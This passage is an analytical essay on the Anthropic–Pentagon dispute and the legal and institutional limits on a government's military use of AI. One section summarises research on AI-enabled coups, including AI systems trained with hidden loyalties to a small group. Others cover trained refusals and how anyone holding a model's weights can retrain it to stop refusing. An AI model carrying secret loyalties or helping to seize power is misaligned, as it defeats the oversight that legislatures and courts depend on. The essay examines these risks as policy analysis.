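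Different wording cannot explain the disagreement over free speech, because the First Amendment to the US Constitution applies to both designations and forbids the government to punish a company for criticising it. Hegseth also signed both on the same day in the same dispute. Judge Lin relied partly on Michael's memorandum, which said the risk had grown as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press, and on Hegseth's announcement, in which he attacked the company's "arrogance" and ideology. The majority thought the department had simply excluded a supplier that would not accept its terms.

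The order of events gives the majority some support, because Hegseth made his threat conditional on whether Anthropic signed, two days before Amodei's public refusal. But Amodei had already published an essay and given an interview on the subject. A dispute about contract terms also cannot explain a ban on all commercial dealings between Anthropic and military contractors, which the government conceded no statute authorised. The evidence of retaliation is therefore stronger for the broad measures, which only Judge Lin reviewed, than for the exclusion from defence work, which the D.C. Circuit upheld.

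Henderson, an appointee of the elder President Bush, thought the government had stretched the 2018 Act too far. In passages quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, she wrote that a contractor in Anthropic's position would have to agree to the Secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". She did not believe Congress intended this. She thought it wanted to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not from an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product.

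Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports its argument that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that potentially reaches every government contractor. On 18 November, the administration urged the full court to refuse, saying that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not answered by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably take the case. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive, which is a thin basis for a forecast. Unless the court reverses this ruling too, contractors have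 to keep Claude out of their work for the department.

### Restrictions trained into the model

A contract can forbid a use of AI without making that use any harder. To stop it in practice, a developer can run a separate monitor that blocks certain requests or train the model to decline them. Trained refusals are part of the weights, so they work wherever the model runs, even if the developer never sees the requests.

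The courts described Anthropic's technical power over Claude Gov very differently. Judge Lin found that the two disputed restrictions were purely contractual. Claude Gov's monitor records only risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see, and it cannot block anything. Once the model is running on the department's systems, Anthropic cannot read the prompts, change the model or shut it down. It can only offer a new model, which the department tests before deciding whether to install it. The government first warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, but it produced no evidence that this was possible and dropped the argument.

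The D.C. Circuit majority focused on what happens before delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the court considered it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates. Katsas wrote that the company was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". The department could therefore reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage" when needed.

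Both descriptions can be true, since a company with no control over the model it has delivered can still decide how the next one behaves. But the evidence that Anthropic would use this power against the military was weak. The majority pointed to cases where Claude had refused tasks for government users. The one the government repeatedly raised before Judge Lin involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic and its partners worked with the agency to fix the problem. The government also conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

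The majority's best point is that testing cannot cover every situation a model will face in war, and a model trained to avoid one kind of task may unexpectedly refuse a similar one. A commander might therefore prefer a slightly worse model with fewer trained refusals.

The ruling could reach far beyond Anthropic. The leading developers all train their models to refuse some requests, such as for help with biological weapons. On the majority's reading, this training is also manipulation, and whether a supplier is excluded would depend largely on whether the Secretary objected to what its model refuses. The Secretary must still find that an exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. But the D.C. Circuit upheld such findings against a company that had offered to help with its own replacement, so these conditions may not protect other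 suppliers much. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) notes that the Act could now be used against domestic companies whose restrictions conflict with the government's aims.

Trained refusals are also an imprecise way to restrain a government. A model asked to match faces or location records often lacks the information to determine whether they belong to Americans, or whether its answer will go to an analyst or a weapon. A user can split a forbidden project into steps that each look harmless. Anyone who has the weights and some technical skill can retrain the model until it stops refusing. To make these limits hold, a developer has to keep the weights out of the customer's control, but a military that fears losing its supplier will try to gain that control.

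The D.C. Circuit's decision did not give the department a right to an unrestricted Claude. Both statutes let the government remove a product. The government threatened to take one only under the Defense Production Act, which it never used, so no court had to rule on whether it can force an AI company to drop its usage terms. An order to hand over an existing model would resemble the orders for goods that the Act was written to cover. An order to retrain a model so that it stops refusing would demand new work from unwilling engineers and would probably bring a second free speech case.

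### The case for each side

After the April ruling, the acting Attorney General, Todd Blanche, said that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the Department of War, "not a tech company". The argument behind this is democratic. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can forbid a kind of surveillance or weapon, but the public has no vote on Anthropic's usage policy. If suppliers decide which lawful operations the military may carry out, limits on the use of force will depend on the opinions of a few executives, and executives at the next company may have much worse opinions.

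The department also needs to know that its equipment will work. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the restrictions. Judge Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any other role in operational decisions, but even having to make such a call would be hard to accept during a missile attack. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the Trump-aligned America First Policy Institute, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that Lin gave too little weight to uncertainty about whether the equipment will work.

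According to WFMD, department spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in the two uses Anthropic prohibits: mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If that is true, the restrictions would have done little to limit the department, and the dispute was mainly about who decides how the AI is used.

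Anthropic has two answers. The first is that "lawful" is too weak a limit, because lawmakers did not write the existing rules with AI in mind. For example, an agency may lawfully buy large amounts of commercial data about people's movements and purchases, but without AI it would need thousands of analysts to turn this data into a profile of every citizen. The second is that Parnell's assurance cannot bind whoever runs the department next. Patell and Guest find the same problem in promises between states.

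The other answer is that Claude is not reliable enough. Amodei told the department that, given the harm a mistake could do, the model could not be trusted with lethal autonomous warfare. A developer that refuses for this reason is not trying to command the army, any more than a manufacturer is when it won't certify a part for a use it hasn't tested. The developer also knows more than its customer about how its model fails. This argument is stronger for weapons than for surveillance. Amodei did warn that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, but he worried more that AI would make surveillance too effective. The argument also gets weaker as models improve, and eventually only the moral objection will be left.

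The two sides' positions conflict less than their rhetoric implies. The government's argument is a good reason to buy from another supplier, and Amodei offered to help it do so. Judge Lin stressed that the department may choose any AI supplier it likes. The positions conflict only if the government punishes a company for refusing or compels it to supply, or if no other supplier is available. In the last case, a company's right to decline business gives it the veto that Hegseth complained about.

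### What the refusal achieved

Anthropic kept both restrictions and stayed in business. Losing the $200 million award mattered little to a company with so much private capital. The more serious threat was to its business with other customers. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the government's measures, and the company told the court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". This threat came from the government's power over thousands of contractors rather than from its payments to Anthropic. Judge Lin's injunction removed most of the threat within a month. A smaller company that depended on defence work might have given in before a court could help.

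The refusal may have brought Anthropic some business. The D.C. Circuit cited a message in which Amodei told staff that the public saw them as "the heroes" and that Claude was second in the App Store. A rich company with access to independent courts can therefore hold out against a government's terms.

The effect on the government was smaller. At the meeting in February, Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic.

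OpenAI says the agreement lets the department use its models for all lawful purposes. The agreement also refers to existing law and policy on surveillance and on human control of weapons, and OpenAI said these rules would continue to apply as they stood at signing even if the government later relaxed them. OpenAI supplies the models only through the cloud, with its own safety systems and cleared staff involved. Within days, after public criticism, it added a clause prohibiting the intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. Amodei told his employees that the safety arrangements were "safety theater". They look weaker than Anthropic's two prohibitions, because they mostly restate limits the government already accepts. But OpenAI kept control of the servers, which Anthropic did not have over Claude Gov, so OpenAI may be better able to notice a breach.

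Other developers accepted similar or looser terms. A few days before the ultimatum, Elon Musk's xAI reportedly agreed to allow all lawful uses on classified systems. In April 2026 Google reportedly signed an agreement for any lawful government purpose. Under its reported terms, the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google has no right to veto lawful operations. In May the department announced agreements for its classified networks with a longer list of companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia.

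The department did have to give up a model that it valued and had already cleared for secret work, and it allowed itself six months for the change. A new contract can be announced within hours, but Anthropic's clearance had taken a year and a half. The department therefore probably lost time and some quality because of the refusal. It still had access to frontier AI, and there is no public evidence that the refusal stopped any surveillance programme or weapon.

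The government did not give up Anthropic's technology completely. In April the company announced Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity abilities, and briefed officials at several agencies. According to press reports that Judge Lin cited, the National Security Agency, part of the Department of War, had begun to use it. Officials evidently wanted the best model available, even though their own department had called the company a danger to national security.

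### Project Maven

Google's withdrawal from Project Maven is the best-known earlier refusal. The Pentagon started the project in 2017 to identify people, vehicles and buildings in drone video with software. When Google's part in it became public in 2018, thousands of employees signed a protest letter and about a dozen resigned. In June Google told its staff it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. It then published AI principles that ruled out work on weapons.

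Google kept working on the project for months, which gave the Pentagon time to find replacements. Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over much of the work, and other contractors, including the weapons maker Anduril, took on parts of it. The project then grew well beyond what Google had worked on. In 2024 the army gave Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven system, and a year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to almost $1.3 billion. Google removed the pledge on weapons from its principles in February 2025, less than seven years after adopting it.

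The Maven protest changed Google's conduct for several years but had little effect on what the Pentagon could do. Software for recognising objects in video was already fairly common in 2018, and several companies could supply it. Far fewer companies make frontier models, so a refusal today should have more effect, although the speed of OpenAI's agreement suggests that a government can replace a supplier that refuses even when there are only a handful of others.

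### One supplier or all of them

A government needs only one willing supplier. Suppose four developers could each provide an adequate model for some use, and each has an 80% chance of refusing, whatever the others do. The chance that all four refuse is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, so the government has about a 59% chance of finding a supplier. If each developer has only a 50% chance of refusing, the chance that all four refuse falls to about 6%.

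Each developer's decision to accept or refuse affects the others' decisions. Judge Lin concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, which would discourage other companies from refusing. A refusal also leaves business for competitors. But if current models are too unreliable for autonomous weapons, every developer has the same reason to refuse. Employees can also press their companies to refuse. OpenAI and Google staff filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, although both companies went on to supply the department. Skilled researchers are hard to replace, so employees who act together across several companies might achieve more than one company's management can.

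Developers that agreed to refuse a government's terms would run a legal risk, because American competition law restricts joint boycotts. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court held that lawyers in Washington had broken the law when they jointly refused to take court-appointed cases until the city raised their fees. AI companies could argue that they were acting on principle and not for money, but they could not be sure of winning. Each company can safely adopt the same restriction independently, but their unity would last only until one of them saw an advantage in dropping it.

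The department could still obtain AI even if every leading developer refused its terms. It could adapt a model whose weights are public, or train its own in the computing centres it wants Congress to fund. Either model would probably be worse than the best commercial ones for some time, so a united refusal could cause significant delay, whereas Anthropic's caused little. A united refusal would also make the democratic objection much stronger, since a few companies would be denying an elected government something the law allows. Legislators could avoid that objection by prohibiting the use themselves, and a statute would bind the department whichever model it used.

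## Laws and checks that limit a government's own use of AI

A government strong enough to enforce a law is usually strong enough to repeal or ignore it. The sceptic's third premise, that the law does not bind the state that makes it, rests on this reasoning. A state can ban AI mass surveillance and then lift the ban once the surveillance looks useful. Promises to rival states have the same weakness, but at home a government can address it by dividing power so that no part of the state can break the promise alone.

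### How a ruler makes a promise believable

The best-known account of how divided power does this is about debt. In *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), Douglass North and Barry Weingast asked why people became much more willing to lend to the English crown after 1688. The Stuart kings had forced subjects to lend, repaid late or not at all, and dismissed judges who got in their way. In 1672 Charles II stopped most payments to the bankers who had financed him. Since nobody could make a king pay, even a king who meant to repay had trouble borrowing.

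After the Glorious Revolution of 1688–89, the crown could no longer break its promises alone. Parliament took control of taxation, and the king lost the power to suspend laws. An act of 1701 ended the crown's power to dismiss judges at will. The crown could now default only if Parliament agreed, and lenders had many allies there. Parliament had also removed two kings within living memory. Parliament could not easily rule arbitrarily either, because it needed royal consent to pass laws and independent judges applied them. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on the crown's loans fell from as much as 14% in the early 1690s to about 3% by the end of the 1730s.

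The main objection is that the new constitution cannot explain all of this. Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt*, found that British interest rates stayed high and unstable for decades after 1688, rising and falling with wars. Stasavage (2003), in *Public Debt and the Birth of the Democratic State*, argued that Parliament's veto reassured lenders only when those who held it wanted to repay. Borrowing was cheaper under the Whigs, who had close ties to creditors, than under the Tories, whose landowning supporters paid much of the tax. On this view, divided power gives someone the means to enforce a promise, but they also need a reason to enforce it.

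A state resembles the Stuart crown if a single body funds AI, uses it and makes the laws about it. In the United States, the executive uses the AI, Congress funds it and writes the statutes, and courts interpret them, so it isn't true of states in general that one body does all three. But Stasavage's objection applies here too, since Congress will restrain military AI only if a majority wants to. The crown's lenders knew when they had not been paid and could refuse the next loan, whereas people under surveillance often don't know about it, and foreigners in the path of an autonomous weapon have no vote. A government that keeps its promises about AI also gets no reward as immediate as cheaper credit.

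China has much less division of power. The Communist Party leads the legislature and the courts as well as the government, so no separate body could enforce a promise that the leadership wanted to break. China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public but not systems that institutions develop and use internally. Officials may still face discipline from above, which can restrain a ministry or a province but not the leadership.

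### Control of the budget

Congress can refuse to fund a programme, and it used this power against an early attempt at automated mass surveillance. In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, started Total Information Awareness under John Poindexter, a retired admiral. Its researchers wanted to search records of travel, purchases, communications and much else for patterns that might precede a terrorist attack. After an outcry in the press, Congress barred the Pentagon in February 2003 from using the system on Americans without congressional approval. DARPA renamed the programme Terrorism Information Awareness that May. In September Congress removed its funding from the 2004 defence budget and closed the office that ran it. The Pentagon had only about $10 million for the central system in 2003 and wanted $20 million for 2004, although the research programmes that fed into it cost considerably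 more.

The same law had an exception for foreign intelligence, with the details in a classified annex. In 2006 the journalist Shane Harris reported in *National Journal* that two of the programme's most important parts had moved to a research office at the headquarters of the National Security Agency (NSA). The prototype of the central system, for which a contractor had won a $19 million contract, was renamed "Basketball", and a set of tools to help analysts anticipate attacks was renamed "Topsail". The programme's research on protecting privacy did not continue.

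In this case, Congress ended the public programme but allowed some of the work to continue in secret. The executive did not defy Congress, although the case is often cited as proof that Congress cannot stop a surveillance programme. The people who had objected could no longer press their representatives about the work because they didn't know it was continuing.

The Reagan administration defied Congress over Nicaragua. Starting in 1982, Congress passed a series of limits, known as the Boland Amendments, on American support for the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. The first prohibited the CIA and the Pentagon from spending money "for the purpose of overthrowing" that government. The administration continued its support and said it had a different purpose. Congress then capped the aid at $24 million for 1984, and in October 1984 it cut off military aid through any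 agency involved in intelligence.

Staff of the National Security Council, which advises the president, looked for money elsewhere. Saudi Arabia gave the contras $32 million and Taiwan gave $2 million, together more than Congress had allowed in its last year of funding. The staff also diverted about $3.8 million from secret arms sales to Iran. The White House could argue that the law did not cover the council because it was not an intelligence agency.

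The scheme became public in November 1986. Juries convicted officials including Poindexter, who was Reagan's national security adviser before he worked on surveillance. An appeals court overturned his conviction because testimony he had given Congress under immunity might have influenced the trial. President George H. W. Bush pardoned six other people in 1992. The episode badly damaged Reagan's presidency, but the law had not stopped the funding, and few of those responsible suffered lasting legal consequences.

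Saudi Arabia and Taiwan could replace Congress's money in the 1980s because a guerrilla war was cheap. The $46.0 billion that the Pentagon wants for its AI arsenal is more than 1,300 times what they gave. Few foreign governments could provide that much, and the computing centres it would pay for would be hard to hide. Running a model that the department already has is far cheaper. An agency that wanted to use a licensed model to profile protesters might need only a few staff and part of an ordinary software budget. A legislature can therefore use its control of the budget to do a lot to slow a government that wants to build its own AI, but much less to limit what officials do with AI they already have.

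Congress can also withhold smaller sums to get information. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, notes that the Senate's version of the annual defence policy bill restricts officials' travel until they meet certain objectives. But the executive can resist. In late 2026 President Trump directed federal contractors to tell the White House when Congress requests information about their work, and to work with the White House on their replies, according to a news item in Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*. AI companies with federal contracts could be among Congress's best sources on how the government uses their models, so the directive may also weaken Congress's control of the budget.

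### Exemptions for defence and national security

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 does not apply to systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption covers private contractors as well as ministries, because it depends on the system's purpose, not on who runs it.

The EU AI Act limits police use of live facial recognition in public places, but it exempts systems used only for national security. An intelligence service could use facial recognition software under that exemption, but if it lent the software to the police to look for burglars, the Act would apply to that use. Governments that want to avoid the Act therefore have an incentive to describe more of their work as national security. They also decide first what counts as national security, because the EU's treaties make it the sole responsibility of each member state. Those treaties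 are also the main reason for the exemption, which EU legislators could not easily have left out.

The Council of Europe, a 46-member organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI and human rights for signature in September 2024. The convention does not cover national defence. Governments that join also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although these activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law.

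That condition has some force in Europe, because the European Court of Human Rights can hear complaints about intelligence services. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), it held that Britain's mass interception of communications had violated the right to privacy. The court still allowed mass interception, but required better safeguards, such as independent approval before interception begins. The campaigners had filed their complaint in 2013, and Britain had replaced the law in question by the time they won. Rulings that take eight years may discourage careless surveillance laws, but they offer little protection against an AI system that can profile a population in a week.

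### American rules on autonomous weapons

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued to itself in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development begins and again before the armed forces receive them.

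The directive neither prohibits autonomous weapons nor requires a person to approve each attack. Some systems, such as supervised defences that shoot down incoming missiles, need no senior review, and the deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. The directive also doesn't cover surveillance. Its greatest weakness is that the department can rewrite it on its own. It still has some value because it slows hasty projects and makes particular officials answerable for them.

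Congress is considering putting much of this into law through the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence policy bill for 2027. The Senate Armed Services Committee completed its version on 10 June 2026, three and a half months after Anthropic's refusal. That version would require systems to let operators supervise them, intervene and take manual control, and to record how they selected their targets, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would also create a register of failures and near misses, and prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

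The draft is meant both to control military AI and to speed up its use. It urges the department to "maximize uses" of AI, and the Senate Armed Services Committee's summary lists a department-wide system for deploying AI agents "at scale and speed". The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" comes from the directive, which has never clearly defined it, though the new design requirements would make it more specific. The Pentagon's independent testing office would have to check that the weapons work against enemies who adapt to them, but the Arms Control Association points out that the department wants to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. The draft would still let the department use AI to choose nuclear targets, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would prohibit.

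It is less clear how much the draft would limit domestic surveillance. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes a ban on using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. The Arms Control Association considers the draft less specific on surveillance than rival proposals from Democratic senators. The draft largely follows a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. BillTrack50's summary (2026) of what appears to be that bill mentions only certain kinds of warrantless surveillance. The difference matters because agencies don't need a warrant for data they buy. A bill by Senator Elissa Slotkin would require an individual legal basis for domestic monitoring, according to congress.wiki's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026). An agency searching everyone's data for suspicious patterns could hardly meet that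 standard, because it starts with no particular person in mind. But Slotkin's bill would let the Secretary of Defense personally waive its restrictions on autonomous lethal force.

None of this was law at the start of December 2026. The House passed its own version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. It includes a programme for reporting AI incidents, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The version that the House committee sent to the floor also had a framework for deploying AI models faster, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticises what appears to be the House text for not strengthening human oversight. The full Senate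 never debated its version because a July vote to begin debate failed amid disputes over spending and the conflict with Iran.

Staff from the two chambers have been negotiating a common text since September. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) predicted no vote before December and said the bill would probably pass eventually, although the senior Democrat on the House committee was unsure whether Trump would sign it. Democrats will control both chambers from January. Democrats proposed the Senate's AI rules and the committee's Republican majority accepted them, so the rules may survive a delay, but the negotiators could still weaken or drop them.

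The Pentagon has set milestones for creating an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, according to a news item in Defense Daily's *Navy Nominations Clear Committee, Top Two Excluded From En Bloc Vote*. It is going ahead without waiting for the defence bill, in which support for the command looked tenuous.

If Congress passes the Senate's rules, the department will no longer be able to remove them on its own. A later Congress could repeal them, but only with majorities in both chambers and either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. North and Weingast described this kind of protection. It makes breaking a promise harder and more public, and it gives anyone who objects several chances to stop it.

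A law also needs someone who can enforce it. Anthropic could challenge the government in court because it was losing business and had the documents to prove it. A person whom an AI system secretly profiles has no comparable loss or documents to show a court. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a foreign surveillance law because the lawyers and journalists who brought it could not show that the government would intercept their own communications. Enforcing a ban on surveillance may therefore depend on Congress's intelligence committees, internal inspectors and leaks. The Senate draft's requirement to record how a weapon selects its targets would help inspectors if they are independent and can see the records.

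### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Laws have restrained governments partly because rulers need other people to carry out their orders. A president who wants to arrest opponents needs police officers, prison guards and clerks, and some of them may refuse, delay or talk to a journalist. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that if AI systems can do the work of soldiers and officials, a small group might seize power without persuading many people to help.

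They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone who builds or trains the systems could give them loyalties that would stay hidden even after the armed forces adopted the systems. Or a few people could get exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or weapons design. All three are easier for people who already run a government or a leading AI company. The argument assumes AI much more capable and reliable than present systems, so it is a warning about possible future systems rather than current military AI.

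Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that developers train their models to follow certain rules, such as refusing to help with a coup, and that audits check for secret loyalties. They want several bodies to have access to the most capable AI, so that a legislature or a court would not be helpless against an executive that had it. Governments would also buy military AI from more than one supplier, and no single official would control enough of it to overthrow the state. They would prefer that governments avoid creating one central AI project unless other dangers made it necessary, and any such project would need protection against takeover from inside.

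These safeguards are often meant to restrain the same people who would have to adopt them. The proposal's best answer to this problem is to adopt them early, while nobody knows who will control the most powerful systems and every party has reason to fear that its opponents will. This is plausible where power regularly changes hands, but much less so where one party expects to stay in office. Giving more bodies access to a powerful model also creates more places where someone can steal or misuse it.

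An instruction to refuse coups is also hard to apply when it matters most. In a disputed election, each candidate may claim to be the lawful president and accuse the other of a coup. A military AI would have to choose between them or stop working. If it stopped, the side with more human soldiers might win.

*Law-Following AI* (2025), by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and colleagues, proposes a broader rule. Developers would design AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, to refuse seriously illegal actions even when their users order them. The law would place duties directly on the agents without necessarily giving them rights. The proposal contrasts these agents with "AI henchmen", which obey their users and break the law whenever that helps the users. It gives priority to agents that exercise government power. A police officer who receives an illegal order can refuse it and may face prosecution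 for obeying. The threat of prison does not deter an AI agent that replaces the officer, so unless its designers make it respect the law, the replacement removes a check that the constitution had relied on.

This answers part of the sceptic's premise, because the law would take effect when someone gives the order rather than years later in court. It also avoids the complaint that a private company is imposing its opinions on an elected government, since legislators set the limits. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses", and it would struggle to explain why it needed a model willing to help with unlawful ones.

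If a government's AI agents must refuse illegal orders, someone has to decide what the law requires. In 2002, lawyers at the US Justice Department advised the CIA that waterboarding would not violate the federal ban on torture. An AI agent that deferred to the executive's lawyers would have accepted that advice. One that overruled them would be acting as an unappointed judge, and its designers would have great influence over its rulings. The agent could instead refuse only clear and serious violations and send doubtful cases to a person outside the chain of command, but the protection would then cover fewer cases and the agent would work more slowly.

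Law-following AI also cannot protect people from harmful uses that are legal, such as profiling them from purchased data. If legislators later legalized something worse, the AI would help with that too. The proposal makes it harder for one branch to break the law, but offers little protection if all the branches agree to change the law.

### Models the state trains itself

These safeguards work best when a company makes the model and keeps control of its weights. A state that trains its own model decides whether to make it refuse any requests, and no supplier can object or withdraw. This may become a practical problem if Congress pays for the computing centres that the Pentagon wants.

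Some pending American bills would apply to a model that no company's usage policy covers. The U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), by Senator Mark Kelly, covers AI that the department develops itself as well as AI it buys. So does the U.S. Senate's *HALO Act* (2026), by Senator Adam Schiff, which deals with AI that helps to choose or engage targets and calls for accountable individuals for each system. Outsiders would still need a way to find out whether the department was complying.

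*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how oversight might work if the US government took direct control of AGI development. Congress would set up a board of technical experts with the legal power to approve or reject important decisions, such as whether to train a new model or give an existing one wider permissions. Internal auditors would examine how the project manages its risks, and a separate team would estimate the probability of a catastrophe at each stage. Staff who disagreed with their managers could use a formal process that had to resolve the dispute, and a representative would keep their names secret. The project would also prepare a plan for what to do if insiders tried to seize power.

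The proposal mainly addresses accidents and loss of control, and is less convincing as protection against an abusive president. Warnings about dangerous capabilities would go to the board, the auditors, the risk team and selected officials in the executive branch. These warnings would help leaders who want to know about a danger, but would not stop leaders from misusing the AI themselves. The board could refuse to approve a new model, but the president might replace its members. The Supreme Court has strengthened the president's power to dismiss the heads of executive agencies, notably in *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020).

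Recent experience with inspectors general, who investigate federal departments from within, is also discouraging. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the one at the Pentagon, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors.

A stronger arrangement would place some checks outside the executive. Congress could employ its own technical staff with security clearances, give them access to the model and its training records, and require the project to preserve both. A court like the one that approves foreign intelligence surveillance could decide whether to authorise particularly dangerous uses. The staff and the court would need to keep secrets, so the public would have to trust them without seeing much of their work, as it does with the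 intelligence committees now. Congress would have the most leverage to demand these checks before it paid for the computing centres.

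## Past cases of states shut out of projects they had paid for

Several governments have helped to pay for a strategic technology and then failed to get it from their partners. Their later efforts are the best historical evidence on the sceptic's fourth premise, that a funder that is refused a technology gets it another way. Britain contributed to the American atomic bomb and then built its own, and China joined Europe's satellite navigation project before building its own system. Iran lent money for a uranium enrichment plant in France but learned to enrich uranium itself only decades later. Turkey helped to develop the F-35 fighter and still has no equivalent.

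### Britain and the atomic bomb

Britain contributed ideas and people more than money. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two émigré physicists in Birmingham, predicted that a fairly small mass of uranium-235 could sustain an explosive chain reaction. A government committee concluded in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible, and Britain gave the committee's reports to the American scientists reviewing the question. Fakley (1983), in *The British Mission*, puts British spending in 1943 at only about half a million pounds, when the American estimate for the whole project already exceeded $1 billion. Britain then gave up on building a bomb during the war and sent scientists to the United States. About 35 worked at Berkeley and 19 at Los Alamos, where six of them led joint groups. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, praised their work but thought the US could have managed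 without them.

The Americans had already cut back the exchange of information once, in 1942, after the army took over the project. Churchill pressed Roosevelt to restore it, and in August 1943 they signed the *Quebec Agreement* (1943). It called for scientists in the two countries working on the same problems to share their research fully. The countries would share information about the design and operation of large plants only as far as this helped to finish the bomb quickly. Neither country could use the bomb against anyone else without the other's consent, and the American president would decide what commercial benefits Britain got after the war. A year later, in *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), the two leaders agreed that full military and commercial collaboration should continue after Japan's defeat until both sides agreed to end it.

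These promises had little force after the war. Brown writes in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* that Roosevelt never told any member of his government about the 1944 deal. In November 1945 his successor, Harry Truman, signed a memorandum with Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, and his Canadian counterpart that called for "full and effective cooperation". Attlee thought this entitled Britain to American help with its planned plutonium reactors, because Britain had given up its own project during the war. According to Arneson's State Department memorandum, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, Truman replied that he had agreed to share only basic science. American officials also worried that reactors in Britain would be exposed to attack in a future war.

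Congress settled the dispute with the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which Truman signed that August. It banned exchanges with other nations about industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress was satisfied that effective international safeguards existed. Anyone who passed on secret data to help a foreign country risked up to 20 years in prison. Only treaties approved by the Senate and international agreements that Congress approved later could override the Act, and the wartime promises were neither. Roosevelt had hidden his promise from the legislators whose support it needed, so divided power, which had made the English crown's promises to its lenders more believable, helped to break this one.

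Uranium still gave Britain some leverage. Under an arrangement of July 1946, Britain and the US split new ore equally, so stocks built up in Britain while the American programme ran short. In January 1948 the two countries replaced the Quebec Agreement with an understanding that gave the US most of the available ore and ended Britain's veto over the use of the bomb, leaving Britain with little to bargain with. In return, Britain got information in nine agreed areas, though Arneson acknowledges that the US shared less than Britain wanted.

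Meanwhile Britain was building its own bomb. Officials had begun planning plutonium production in September 1945, and ministers secretly approved a weapons programme in January 1947. Britain held its first test on 3 October 1952 in the Monte Bello Islands off western Australia, just over six years after the Atomic Energy Act became law (Atomic Archive, *Britain Goes Nuclear*). According to UK Defence Journal, the engineer Leonard Owen said after the test that the Act "was probably one of the best things that happened", because it had made Britain think for itself. But the US tested a far more powerful thermonuclear device a month later, and Britain did not match it until 1957.

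British scientists' experience in the American project greatly helped Britain build its own bomb. Fakley, an official at Britain's defence ministry, writes that the post-war programme would have taken a very different course without it. Yet the Soviet Union, which had paid for none of the American research, tested a bomb three years before Britain did. It did so through espionage, backed by a large industrial effort. Klaus Fuchs, a member of the British team at Los Alamos, had given it secrets about the bomb's design.

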